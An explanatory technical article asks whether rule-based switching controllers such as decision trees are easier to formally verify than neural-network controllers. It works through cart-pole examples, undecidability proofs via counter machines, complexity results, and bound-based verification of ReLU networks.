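# Are rule-based switching controllers easier to verify than neural ones?

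## What the claim says and what verifying a controller means

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the machine's current condition and sets what it does next. Thermostats and the software that keeps a drone level are both controllers. Some controllers consist of a few explicit rules, such as turning the heater on when the room is colder than 19 degrees. Others are neural networks, which engineers often train by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts the network by trial and error until it receives a high numerical reward. Verifying a controller means proving mathematically that the machine never enters a forbidden condition while the controller runs it, from any starting point in a stated range.

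Researchers often say that rule-based controllers permit such proofs and that neural ones do not, or only with much more effort. But "easier to verify" can mean several things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### The claim and the reasons for it

Two papers from 2018 argue that rule-based controllers are easier to verify. Both call the controller a policy, as is usual in reinforcement learning. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) replaced the neural network with a short program in a restricted language of sensor readings, arithmetic and if-then-else. They found the program by searching for one that imitates a trained network. Their program for balancing a pole on a moving cart has a single condition and two actions. Such a policy is ordinary source code, so existing tools for proving properties of code apply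 to it. They used these tools to prove bounds on the outputs of a car-racing program. The corresponding network had three layers of 600 nodes each, while Reluplex, a leading solver for neural networks at the time, had been shown to work only on networks up to 300 nodes wide.

In the same year, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama made a similar argument for decision trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. A decision tree is a nest of yes-or-no tests on the machine's state, with an action at the end of each branch. They obtained their trees by distillation, in which a learning algorithm fits a tree to examples of the actions a trained network chooses in many states. They wrote that trees are "highly structured", so an off-the-shelf solver such as Z3, which decides whether logical and arithmetical constraints have a solution, can often determine whether a tree is safe. They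 called verifying networks "typically very inefficient if not infeasible".

The remark about Reluplex concerns one solver from 2017 and matters less as solvers improve. The other reasons are that there are few rules, a person can read them, and existing solvers can handle them. These reasons depend on the policy being small, but Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for the video game Pong and 9,757 for a simulated running robot.

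Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) still make this claim in *Scheduling That Speaks*, which presents if-then programs for factory scheduling as easier for people to "understand, verify, and edit" than networks. However, their example of policy verification uses t-SNE, which draws many-dimensional data on a flat plot. Odd behaviour may show up in such a plot, but its absence there doesn't prove that the policy has none.

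Rules, however, jump at their boundaries, so two almost identical states can get opposite actions. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues pointed out in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023) that a smooth network gives similar actions to similar states, which helps methods that follow whole sets of states through time.

### A tree that balances a pole

One of the trees that Schilling and colleagues verified is small enough to write out, and it will serve to introduce the vocabulary. A cart runs left and right on a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top. Cart and pole are the plant, the physical or simulated system under control. Four numbers make up its state: the cart's position p and velocity v, the pole's angle θ from the vertical (in radians, negative to the left), and the rate ω at which that angle changes. The policy maps the state to an action u,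 which is −1 for a push to the left and +1 for a push to the right:

- if θ ≤ −0.014, push left;
- otherwise, if ω ≤ −0.201, push left;
- otherwise, push right.

The cart goes left when the pole leans left or is swinging left fast enough, and right in all other cases. The choice does not depend on the cart's position or velocity. This is a switching policy, a finite set of explicit conditions that each lead to a fixed action or a simple control law.

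The plant obeys these equations of motion, where a dot means the rate of change over time:

$$\dot p = v, \qquad \dot v = \psi - \tfrac{1}{22}\,\varphi\cos\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = \varphi$$

Here ψ = (10u + 0.05 ω² sin θ)/1.1 is mostly the push, and φ, the angular acceleration of the pole, is 9.8 sin θ − ψ cos θ divided by a positive quantity that depends only on the angle. The gravity term, 9.8 sin θ, tips a leaning pole further, and the push term swings the pole the opposite way to the cart. Near θ = −0.014, gravity contributes about −0.14 to the numerator and the push about 9.1 in either direction. For a motionless pole, the numerator is therefore about +9.0 at θ = −0.0141 and about −9.2 at θ = −0.0139. The jump is this reversal of the pole's acceleration over a difference of 0.0002 radians in the angle.

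The closed loop is the plant and the policy running together, with each one's output feeding into the other. The policy sets the push only once every 0.02 time units, an interval called the control period, and the push stays fixed in between. If the pole crosses θ = −0.014 just after the push is set, the push doesn't change until the next control period.

Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, set out the standard mathematical model for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden changes. A hybrid automaton has finitely many modes, each with its own equations of motion. Each switch between modes has a guard, which is a condition on the state under which the switch may happen. In Henzinger's thermostat, the temperature x falls at the rate 0.1x in the "off" mode and changes at the rate 5 − 0.1x in the "on" mode. The heater may come on once x is below 19 and must come on when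 x reaches 18.

The cart-pole tree becomes a hybrid automaton with two modes, one for each push. An extra variable t measures the time since the tree was last evaluated. When t reaches 0.02, the automaton enters the push-left mode if θ ≤ −0.014 or ω ≤ −0.201, enters the push-right mode otherwise, and resets t to zero. On a plot with θ on the horizontal axis and ω on the vertical axis, the push-right region is everything above and to the right of the point (−0.014, −0.201). Its L-shaped edge is the switching boundary.

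A neural policy for the same job could be a small ReLU network with four inputs, one hidden layer of, say, sixteen units, and two outputs. Each hidden unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of p, v, θ and ω, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's two outputs are weighted sums of those sixteen numbers. They are the scores for "left" and "right", and the higher score wins. Within each region of states where the same hidden units are positive, both scores are linear in the state, so the network is also a collection of if-then cases. Nobody has written these cases down as rules, and there can be as many as 2,517 of them, because sixteen flat cuts can divide a four-dimensional space into that many pieces.

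This network also has a switching boundary, wherever its two scores are equal, but a network that outputs a force anywhere between −1 and 1 has none. The difficulty with jumps therefore comes from choosing among a short list of actions, as the cart-pole tree and some networks do.

### What a proof has to establish

Verifying a controller usually means proving a reach-avoid property, which holds if every run from a given set of starting states reaches a goal set within the allowed time without first entering an unsafe set. For example, a drone may have to reach the end of a corridor without leaving it. For the cart-pole tree, the avoid condition is the important one, and it requires the pole's angle to stay between −0.06 and 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees either way). The starting states fill two boxes. In the first, each of the four state variables lies between −0.05 and 0.05. In the second,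 the cart is still at the centre, θ lies between −0.025 and 0.025, and ω lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

Running a controller many times cannot verify it, because the boxes contain infinitely many states. Schilling and colleagues simulated the tree from the corners of the starting set and from 100 random states inside it. The angle seemed to stay within the limits, though some runs came close to the upper one. A hundred runs from random starts without a failure show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 3 per cent of such starts fail. Ten thousand would lower that figure to 0.03 per cent, but no number of runs would lower it to zero. One of the trees that Bastani and colleagues tested played a simplified Pong perfectly in simulation, but Z3 then found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball.

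Simulation cannot transfer a proof from one policy to another either. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) proves properties of decision trees distilled from neural networks, then uses 10,000 simulated episodes to check whether the networks have the same properties. The trees and networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on the safety properties and by 4.4 on reaching all targets. This is decent evidence that the networks behave much like the trees on typical runs, but it is still an estimate, so anyone who wants to rely on the proof has to deploy the tree.

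A proof covers all runs at once by using the reachable set, which contains every state that the closed loop can enter from the given starting states. Tools can seldom compute this set exactly when the equations of motion are nonlinear, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly other states. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, every real run is safe. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because a real run may never reach them. For the cart-pole tree, this analysis has to handle two cases from the first control decision. The larger starting box straddles θ = −0.014, so the tree pushes left from part of the box and right from the rest, and the analysis has to follow both parts.

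A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it always reaches an answer when one exists. Over-approximation gives soundness but usually loses completeness, since the analysis of a safe system can end in "don't know". Schilling and colleagues prove soundness and a weaker form of completeness for their algorithm, which alternates between sorting the current states by the action they get and following the plant for one control period. The result is an over-approximation if both steps over-approximate, and exact if both are exact. Simulation is not sound, because it can find a violation but cannot rule one out.

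A proof that covers all starting states can still miss a violation if it considers only the plant's state at the moments when the controller is consulted. Suppose the pole were at θ = 0.0599 and still swinging right at ω = 0.07. The tree pushes the cart right, which turns the pole back, but the pole needs a moment to stop. Its angle rises slightly above the limit of 0.06 and falls below it again before the next consultation, 0.02 time units later, so the angle is within the limit at both consultations. Schilling and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a drone that leaves its corridor and returns between two samples, and this is why they work in continuous time. A breach of a fraction of a milliradian hardly matters for the pole, but it does matter if the limit is a wall.

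### Three questions, and three senses of "easier"

Some properties concern the policy alone, such as "whenever the pole leans right by more than 0.03 and is not swinging left, push right". Checking them requires no equations of motion. For the tree, a reader can confirm this property in a moment, because any such state fails both tests. For the network, someone has to show that the "right" score exceeds the "left" score throughout that region. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and describe its tools as the most mature in the field. They also warn that a policy may behave well locally at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors add up.

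Verifying that the closed loop is safe for a limited time is a different problem because it also involves the plant. The result depends on how the set of possible states spreads, bends and meets the switching boundary from one control period to the next. The analysis of the cart-pole tree covers 25 control periods, or 0.5 time units. Keeping the pole up for 25 periods doesn't guarantee that it stays up in the twenty-sixth, so proving safety for unlimited time requires something like an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside.

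The 2018 papers differ in which of these questions they answer. Verma and colleagues proved properties of the policy alone, and their comparison with Reluplex also covers only the policy. Bastani and colleagues checked only the policy for a game whose equations they did not have. They verified one cart-pole tree over ten time steps of a linear approximation, and proved properties without a time limit for two other systems. The papers are clear about what was proved, but "verifiable" becomes misleading when a result on one question is taken as an answer to another. Marzari and colleagues report that closed loops do not even have standard benchmarks, so there is little evidence for a general statement about which policies are easier to verify there.

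"Easier" can be a theoretical claim that an algorithm exists which gives the right answer in every case, even if it is far too slow to use. It can also be a practical claim that a program finishes on the case at hand, which a short list of rules does not guarantee. Schilling and colleagues wrote a five-node cart-pole tree as a hybrid automaton and gave it to JuliaReach, a general tool for computing reachable sets. The tool completed four control periods but got stuck in the fifth, where it first had to split the set of states in two. Their own algorithm, which uses the structure of the tree, finished on the same tree in under a minute.

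Or "easier" may mean that a person can follow the proof. Readable rules give limited help with this. Anyone can trace which push the tree gives in a particular state, which Hu and colleagues rightly count as an advantage of programs over networks. But the proof that the pole stays within 0.06 radians is a long computed list of sets, each a polynomial with an error margin, and nobody checks it by eye. Readability helps more when a proof fails. Bastani and colleagues used the Pong counterexample to find the region where the tree chose badly, then repaired the tree by adding one test at the top.

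## Whether any algorithm can decide safety

No algorithm can decide in every case whether a system will stay safe forever, under either switching or neural policies, even when the plant is very simple. If the system only has to stay safe for a fixed time, algorithms exist for both kinds of policy when the plant and policy are piecewise linear, but the known ones can take exponential time. So the existence of an algorithm doesn't make switching policies easier to verify than neural ones in either case.

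### Undecidable problems

In computer science, a problem is a question with infinitely many instances, such as "does this program ever stop?" asked of every possible program. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance. The question about programs is called the halting problem, and it is the most famous undecidable problem according to *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Krishna and Trivedi, 2015). To see why it is undecidable, suppose a program H could tell, for any program, whether that program stops when given its own text as input. We could then write a second program, D, that runs H on whatever text it receives, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

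A problem is undecidable if the halting problem can be translated into it. Suppose a procedure can turn any program into a controlled plant that becomes unsafe if and only if the program halts. Then an algorithm that decides safety could also decide whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

Such translations often start from a two-counter machine. Its counters, c1 and c2, hold whole numbers from zero upwards, and it follows a numbered list of instructions. INC adds one to a counter. DEC subtracts one, unless the counter is already at zero. JZ jumps to another instruction if a counter is zero, and STOP ends the run. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that these machines can carry out any computation. Two counters are enough because one can store several numbers, for instance a, b and c as 2^a · 3^b · 5^c, while the other serves as scratch space for multiplying and dividing.

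### A decision tree that runs a program

Schilling and colleagues translate any two-counter machine into a plant and a decision tree. The plant has three state variables: x₁ and x₂ for the counters and n for the number of the current instruction. Its only law of motion is that the next state equals the current state plus the action. Take this program, which raises c1 to two and then counts it back down:

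1. INC c1
2. INC c1
3. JZ c1 to 6
4. DEC c1
5. JZ c2 to 3
6. STOP

Since c2 is always zero here, instruction 5 simply means "go back to 3". The corresponding tree chooses which triple to add to (x₁, x₂, n):

- if n ≤ 1, add (1, 0, 1);
- otherwise, if n ≤ 2, add (1, 0, 1);
- otherwise, if n ≤ 3, add (0, 0, 3) when x₁ ≤ 0 and (0, 0, 1) when not;
- otherwise, if n ≤ 4, add (0, 0, 1) when x₁ ≤ 0 and (−1, 0, 1) when not;
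- otherwise, if n ≤ 5, add (0, 0, −2) when x₂ ≤ 0 and (0, 0, 1) when not;
- otherwise, add (0, 0, −6).

Five tests find the current instruction and three more check a counter, so the tree has eight decision nodes. It has nine leaves, the ends of branches where the actions stand. From the starting state (0, 0, 1), the closed loop takes ten steps:

(0,0,1) → (1,0,2) → (2,0,3) → (2,0,4) → (1,0,5) → (1,0,3) → (1,0,4) → (0,0,5) → (0,0,3) → (0,0,6) → (0,0,0)

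Only the STOP instruction can bring n to zero, so if the unsafe set is all states with n = 0, the loop is unsafe exactly when the program stops. Schilling and colleagues make these states the goal instead, which shows that reaching a goal is undecidable too. The argument also works in continuous time, where the state moves in a straight line from each triple to the next. A line between two positive values of n never touches zero, so the loop cannot become unsafe between two control decisions unless the program stops.

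This particular program clearly halts. But an algorithm that could decide safety for every tree with this plant would also decide whether any given program halts.

The difficulty arises even with a single fixed tree. A universal machine is a fixed program that can imitate any other program, given a description of that program coded as a number in one of the counters. Ivan Korec's *Small Universal Register Machines* (1996) presents one with eight counters and 22 instructions, not counting the final stop. Thirteen of the instructions test a counter. The same construction turns the machine into a tree with 35 decision nodes and 36 leaves, over nine state variables. Its 71 nodes are fewer than the 177 in a drone-steering tree that Schilling and colleagues verified. Yet even with Korec's tree and the plant fixed, no algorithm can tell for every starting state whether the loop is safe, although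 a person can read every rule in the tree.

### With a time limit

Safety for these trees becomes decidable if the run is limited to a given number of control periods, which leaves the question of how much computation the decision takes. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, though its running time may grow much faster. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Nobody knows an algorithm for such a problem that avoids exponential time in the worst case.

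Schilling and colleagues prove that the reach-avoid problem for trees and the additive plant is PSPACE-complete. A modest amount of memory is enough because a search for a violation has to store only the current state and the number of steps so far. To show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, they again make the tree simulate a computer, this time one whose memory is a tape just long enough for its input and two end markers. Each tape cell has its own state variable to hold its symbol, and two more variables hold the computer's internal state and its position on the tape.

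The example has three internal states, four symbols and an input of one symbol. The tree has 36 leaves, and the machine has 576 possible configurations, so a run that hasn't accepted its input within 576 steps never will. With an input of ten symbols, the same construction gives a tree of 144 leaves and a limit of about 600 million steps. That limit takes only 30 binary digits to write down, so the description of the problem stays short even when the run to be checked is very long.

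Short time limits make the problem easier, but it remains hard. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) studies piecewise affine maps, which divide the state space into flat-sided regions. In each region, the map multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector to get the next state. The paper counts a limit of T steps as an input of length T, so a long limit no longer has a short description. Deciding whether some state in a starting region reaches a target region within T steps is then NP-complete in two or more dimensions. A proposed solution to an NP problem is quick to check but may be slow to find, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP.

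The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a target B. The digits of one coordinate of the starting state encode the selection, with one digit for each number on the list. At every step, the map removes a digit and, if that digit marks the corresponding number as selected, adds the number to a running total in the other coordinate. A list of 40 numbers allows about a trillion selections, and a single region of starting states encodes all of them. If the starting state is known exactly, simulating T steps gives the answer. The difficulty arises when a whole region of starting states has to be checked, and the cart-pole tree has to be checked over whole boxes of them.

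Computing the whole reachable set can take even more computation than deciding whether the system is safe. In each control period, a tree can split a set of states into as many parts as it has leaves. The cart-pole tree has three leaves, so 25 periods could in principle produce 3²⁵ sets, or about 850 billion. In practice, most sets fall entirely on one side of the switching boundary and need no splitting, which is why Schilling and colleagues could finish the analysis. The worst case therefore doesn't reliably predict how long it takes to analyze a particular tree.

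### Which systems are decidable

Reachability without a time limit is decidable for some hybrid automata, including timed automata. In a timed automaton, every variable is a clock that runs at the same constant rate and that a switch may reset to zero. Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved that reachability for these automata is PSPACE-complete, as Krishna, Mathur and Trivedi (2013) recount in *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata*. The proof sorts the clock readings into finitely many groups. Two readings belong to the same group if their whole parts agree and their fractional parts come in the same order. Both will then pass the same guards in the same sequence, so an algorithm has to follow only one reading from each group.

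Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya extended this result to initialized rectangular automata. In these automata, a variable's rate, or its allowed range of rates, can differ between modes, but any switch that changes it must also reset the variable. The old value then no longer matters, and rescaling turns each variable into a clock. Physical plants rarely satisfy this condition. When the cart-pole tree changes from a left push to a right push, the cart doesn't jump to a preset position and speed. Without the resets, reachability is undecidable even with three clocks and one variable that is not a clock.

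Piecewise-constant systems look more like a plant under a switching policy. Flat boundaries divide the space into regions, and in each region the state moves in a fixed direction at a fixed speed. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved that reachability is decidable for these systems in the plane and undecidable in three dimensions. In the plane, a path can't cross itself, so it eventually visits the regions in a repeating order, and an algorithm can work out where it ends up. In three dimensions, a path can pass over or under its earlier course, which makes it possible to encode a computation in the system.

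Small changes to a system can affect whether reachability is decidable. *Symmetric two-counter machines* (2026) proves that it is decidable for two-counter machines whose update rules stay the same when the two counters are swapped. Krishna and colleagues found a class of hybrid automata for which reachability is decidable. In this class, the system goes through groups of modes in order and never returns to an earlier group. Adding a single unrestricted clock makes reachability undecidable again.

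For piecewise affine maps, one dimension makes the difference. With a single region, reachability is decidable in any dimension. With several regions it is undecidable in the plane, as Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved in 1994. On a line, nobody knows the answer, even for maps with only two intervals. Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine (2023), in *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps*, restate this case as a question about a very short program:

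```
x ← x0
while x ≠ t do
    if x < c then x ← a1·x + b1
    else x ← a2·x + b2
```

All the constants are fractions, and the question is whether the loop ever ends. *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* still listed the question as open in November 2025, and no solution seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

An example from Ghahremani and colleagues helps explain why some cases are easy. Their map sends x to (2/3)x + 2/3 if x is below 1/2, and to (4/3)x − 2/3 otherwise. Starting from 0, it produces 2/3, 2/9, 22/27, 34/81 and so on. Every step multiplies the denominator by three, so the map can reach a target with denominator 81 only at the fourth step, and that is the only step we need to check. *Reachability problems for PAMs* (Kurganskyy and Potapov, 2015) proved that reachability is decidable whenever no prime divides the numerator of one slope and the denominator of another.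 With slopes of 2/3 and 3/2, the denominator can shrink as well as grow, so we can no longer use it to work out which step to check. Ghahremani and colleagues solved another case, two-interval maps that never send two different points to the same place.

Even a policy with one test and two linear rules, on a plant with one state variable, leads to a question that nobody can answer in general.

### Networks can run the same programs

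A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a linear plant under a ReLU policy that is evaluated once per control period is also a piecewise affine map applied repeatedly. Bazille and colleagues note that reachability is undecidable for piecewise affine maps even when they are continuous, as this one is.

The six-line program shows why. Write r(z) for the output of a ReLU unit, the larger of zero and z. The unit r(1 − x₁) gives 1 when the first counter is zero and 0 when it is one or more. A combination of three units recognises instruction k:

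$$t_k = r(n-k+1) - 2\,r(n-k) + r(n-k-1)$$

This equals 1 when n = k and 0 at every other whole number. A unit in the next layer can then combine the two conditions. For instructions 3 and 4, it is a_k = r(t_k + r(1 − x₁) − 1), which equals 1 only if the program is at instruction k and the first counter is zero. For instruction 5, x₂ takes the place of x₁. The network's outputs are the amounts to add to x₁, x₂ and n:

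$$u_1 = t_1 + t_2 - t_4 + a_4, \qquad u_2 = 0, \qquad u_n = t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + t_4 + t_5 - 6t_6 + 2a_3 - 3a_5$$

At instruction 3, for example, u_n is 3 if the first counter is zero and 1 otherwise, as in the tree. The network needs 19 hidden units in two layers and produces the same ten-step run as the tree. The method works for any counter program, including Korec's universal one, so safety is undecidable for ReLU policies on the same additive plant.

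The result for networks is older than the one for trees. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks, which take their own outputs as inputs at the next step, can simulate any computer program, and they described a universal network of 886 units. Heikki Hyötyniemi gave another proof in *Turing Machines Are Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). A control policy is usually not recurrent, but the closed loop is, because the plant stores the effect of each action and feeds it back to the policy.

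Other controllers have the same problem. In model predictive control, a standard industrial method, the controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem and carries out only the first step. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) proves that, for linear plants, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a controller brings the plant to rest from all starting states. Some plants can theoretically perform any computation without a controller. *A Single Ball on a Billiard Table Can Theoretically Perform Any Computation* (Starr, 2026) reports a result of this kind by Eva Miranda and Isaac Ramos, for one ball bouncing around a specially shaped table. Replacing a network with a tree cannot remove undecidability that comes from the plant.

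### What the theorems mean for one controller

These theorems rule out a method that works for every instance, but it may still be easy to prove whether a particular controller is safe for a given plant and set of starting states. The theorems also assume a fixed controller, but an engineer who needs to certify one drone can change the controller until a proof succeeds.

Undecidability also affects only the "safe" answer. If the additive plant becomes unsafe from a known starting state, simulation will eventually show it, but no method can also recognise every safe case. For the universal tree, under any sound set of axioms, some safe starting states have no proof of safety. If every safe state had a proof, one could simulate the loop while listing all possible proofs. One of the two searches would always finish, and that would decide halting.

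The constructions also need numbers of unlimited size or precision. The counters in the tree can grow without limit, and maps in the plane store a program's memory in the digits of a coordinate. Real plants, however, stay within a bounded range, and processors round their numbers. Bazille and colleagues show that if every step rounds the state to a fixed number of digits, reachability becomes decidable because there are only finitely many states, but it is still PSPACE-complete. Four state variables of 32 bits each have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, far too many to check one by one. The rounding also happens only in the processor, while the cart and pole move continuously.

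### Allowing a small error

Martin Fränzle made a related objection in 1999. He argued that real systems are noisy, so a system whose safety depends on infinitely precise numbers is unrealistic and an analysis can ignore it. Sicun Gao and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014). The user chooses any positive fraction δ as a tolerance and limits the duration and the number of mode switches. The algorithm then answers either "safe", which means that the system is safe within those limits, or "δ-unsafe", which means that a slightly relaxed version of the system can reach a slightly enlarged unsafe set. Gao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always give a correct answer of this kind.

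*Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) defines the relaxation as loosening every condition by δ, so "greater than zero" becomes "greater than −δ". With δ = 0.001, the limit on the cart-pole's angle shrinks from 0.06 to 0.059. If the algorithm returns "safe", the original limit holds. If it returns "δ-unsafe", the pole may exceed the original limit, or it may only come within δ of it. The user can retry with a smaller δ, which eventually gives "safe" if the system has some margin of safety.

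Allowing a small error tolerance restores decidability over a limited time for both kinds of policy. The method handles sines, exponentials and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations, so it covers the cart-pole equations and networks with smooth units. It also works on real models. For example, *Towards Personalized Prostate Cancer Therapy Using Delta-Reachability Analysis* (2014) applies it to a hybrid model of how prostate cancer progresses under treatment. But the running time is exponential in the worst case, and a smaller tolerance increases it. For linear and polynomial systems, the problem is NP-complete at best.

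The relaxation also changes a tree's behavior more than a smooth network's. The tree pushes left if θ ≤ −0.014. After relaxation by 0.001, it may push left up to −0.013, and it may push right from −0.015 if the pole is not swinging left too fast. Where these ranges overlap, the relaxed system can choose either push at every control period, so it can produce sequences of pushes that the real tree never would. A network with a continuous output would change its force only slightly under the same relaxation. A tree may therefore need a smaller tolerance, and more computing time, before the false alarms disappear.

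Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin proved in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000) that, without a time limit, reachability remains undecidable for hybrid automata even if one treats very similar runs as the same. Reachability is decidable for systems that are robust in the sense Blanc defines in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026). Suppose a disturbance smaller than ε can shift the state at every step. A system is robust if any state that is reachable for every positive ε, however small, is also reachable with no disturbance. If a system is robust in a stronger, quantitative sense, reachability is in PSPACE, and Blanc proves that some of these problems are PSPACE-complete.

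The counter trees can fail this test even when the program's only instruction is to jump to itself while c1 is zero. The tree for this program adds nothing to the state, so without disturbances n stays at 1 forever and the loop is safe. But if a disturbance lowers n by the same amount at every step, n will eventually reach 0, however small that amount is. A time limit helps because, over 1,000 steps for example, disturbances below 0.001 cannot add up to 1. A controller that keeps pushing its plant back towards the middle of the safe region can avoid this build-up without a time limit, because it corrects old disturbances while new ones arrive.

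## Checking the policy without the plant

Properties of the policy alone have the form "for every input in this region, the action satisfies this condition". A proof has to cover only a single evaluation of the policy, though for infinitely many inputs. Algorithms can always decide whether such a property holds, both for decision trees and for ReLU networks, so the two kinds of policy differ only in how much computation the check takes. Checking a single tree takes almost none, while checking a network or a sum of small trees can take exponential time.

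### One tree

Every test in an ordinary decision tree compares one input with a threshold. The tests on the way to a leaf therefore define a box, and the boxes of all the leaves fill the input space without overlapping. To verify that the tree's actions satisfy a condition throughout a region of the input space, a program checks the action of every leaf whose box overlaps that region.

For the cart-pole tree of Schilling and colleagues, suppose the property is "push right whenever θ ≥ 0.01 and ω ≥ 0". The tree has three leaves:

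- θ ≤ −0.014, push left. This box doesn't overlap the region, because no angle is both below −0.014 and above 0.01.
- θ > −0.014 and ω ≤ −0.201, push left. Again there is no overlap, because ω cannot be both below −0.201 and above 0.
- θ > −0.014 and ω > −0.201, push right. This box contains the whole region, and its action is the right one.

That completes the proof, which holds for every position and velocity of the cart because the tree doesn't test them. If the region were θ ≥ 0.01 and ω ≥ −0.3 instead, the middle leaf would overlap it. Any state in the overlap, such as θ = 0.02 and ω = −0.25, would be a real counterexample, so the method never raises a false alarm.

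The check takes roughly as many comparisons as the number of leaves times the number of inputs. The running-robot tree of Bastani and colleagues has 9,757 nodes, which makes 4,879 leaves if that figure counts every node, and a computer can compare that many boxes in well under a second. They conclude that such policies "can be verified efficiently", which is correct for properties of this kind, although they note that they tried only a limited variety of verification tasks. Leaves with a linear control law instead of a fixed action need little more computation, because a linear function on a box is largest and smallest at corners, and the signs of its coefficients determine which ones.

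### Bounds for a network

Verifiers check a network by computing bounds on its output, because it has no list of boxes to go through. The simplest are interval bounds. The verifier starts with the range of each input and works out a range for every unit in the first layer, then the next, and so on to the output.

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units, where r(z) again means the larger of zero and z:

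$$y = r(x) - r(x-0.5), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

The unit r(x) lies between 0 and 1, and r(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. Their difference y is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1, which gives the interval [−0.5, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.5], because y equals x up to x = 0.5 and then stays at 0.5. The interval is too wide because y = −0.5 would require x to be 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. If the property is "y is never negative", interval bounds cannot prove it even though it is true.

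Linear bounds avoid much of this by keeping each unit's dependence on x. Since x is never negative here, r(x) is simply x. The other unit is undecided, which means that the quantity inside it can have either sign. If that quantity z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, two straight lines enclose the unit's output:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; r(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

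With l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, the upper line is 0.5x. So y is at least x − 0.5x, which is never negative, and this proves the property. The verifier uses the lower line to find the upper limit of y. With α = 0, that line is flat and the upper limit is 1, so the bounds are [0, 1].

The verifier can now split the input range at x = 0.5. On the left half, r(x − 0.5) is zero, so y = x. On the right half, r(x − 0.5) equals x − 0.5, so y is 0.5. Neither half has an undecided unit, and together they give the true range, [0, 0.5].

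In this example, α = 1 would have given the same answer without a split. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. But often no choice of slopes is enough without a split. The formula used to recognise an instruction in the network version of the counter machine is r(z + 1) − 2r(z) + r(z − 1), which forms a peak of height 1 at z = 0. For z between −2 and 2, interval bounds give [−4, 4], the best linear bounds give [−1, 2], and the true range is [0, 1]. Splitting once at z = 0 gives the true range.

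Repeating this procedure is called branch-and-bound. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the region, discards every part where the bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again, until no part is left or it finds a counterexample. It can cut an input's range in two, as above, or split on an undecided unit by treating "output zero" and "output positive" as separate cases.

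Other verifiers hand the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an undecided unit with output y, the constraints use a variable s that is either 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,s, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-s)$$

If s = 1, these constraints force y = z, and if s = 0, they force y = 0. The solver then searches through the values of s for all undecided units. Good bounds help here too, because only undecided units need this variable.

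To check a cart-pole network that scores "left" and "right", a verifier bounds the right score minus the left score over a region of states. If the lower bound is positive, the network pushes right everywhere in that region. Unlike for the tree, the region must also limit the cart's position and velocity, because both feed into every hidden unit.

### The worst case for networks and for ensembles

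Each undecided unit has two cases, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. Any one combination is easy to check with a standard linear program because the network is then linear, but 50 undecided units allow up to about 10¹⁵ combinations.

Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the Reluplex solver, proved in 2017 that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The difficulty can be seen from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses. Each clause joins up to three conditions with "or", as in "A or not B or C". Such a list can be turned into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the ReLU unit r(B − A − C) gives 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. An output that subtracts all the clause units from 1 then reaches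 1 only if every clause is true.

Two more units per variable rule out inputs such as 0.5. The expression r(x) − r(2x − 1) is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so another output sums this expression over all variables and must not exceed zero. A verifier that can decide whether any input meets both conditions can solve 3-SAT.

The VNN-COMP competition includes 100 networks of this type, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the thirteen tools solved all of them in 2026, so a particular instance of an NP-complete problem isn't necessarily hard.

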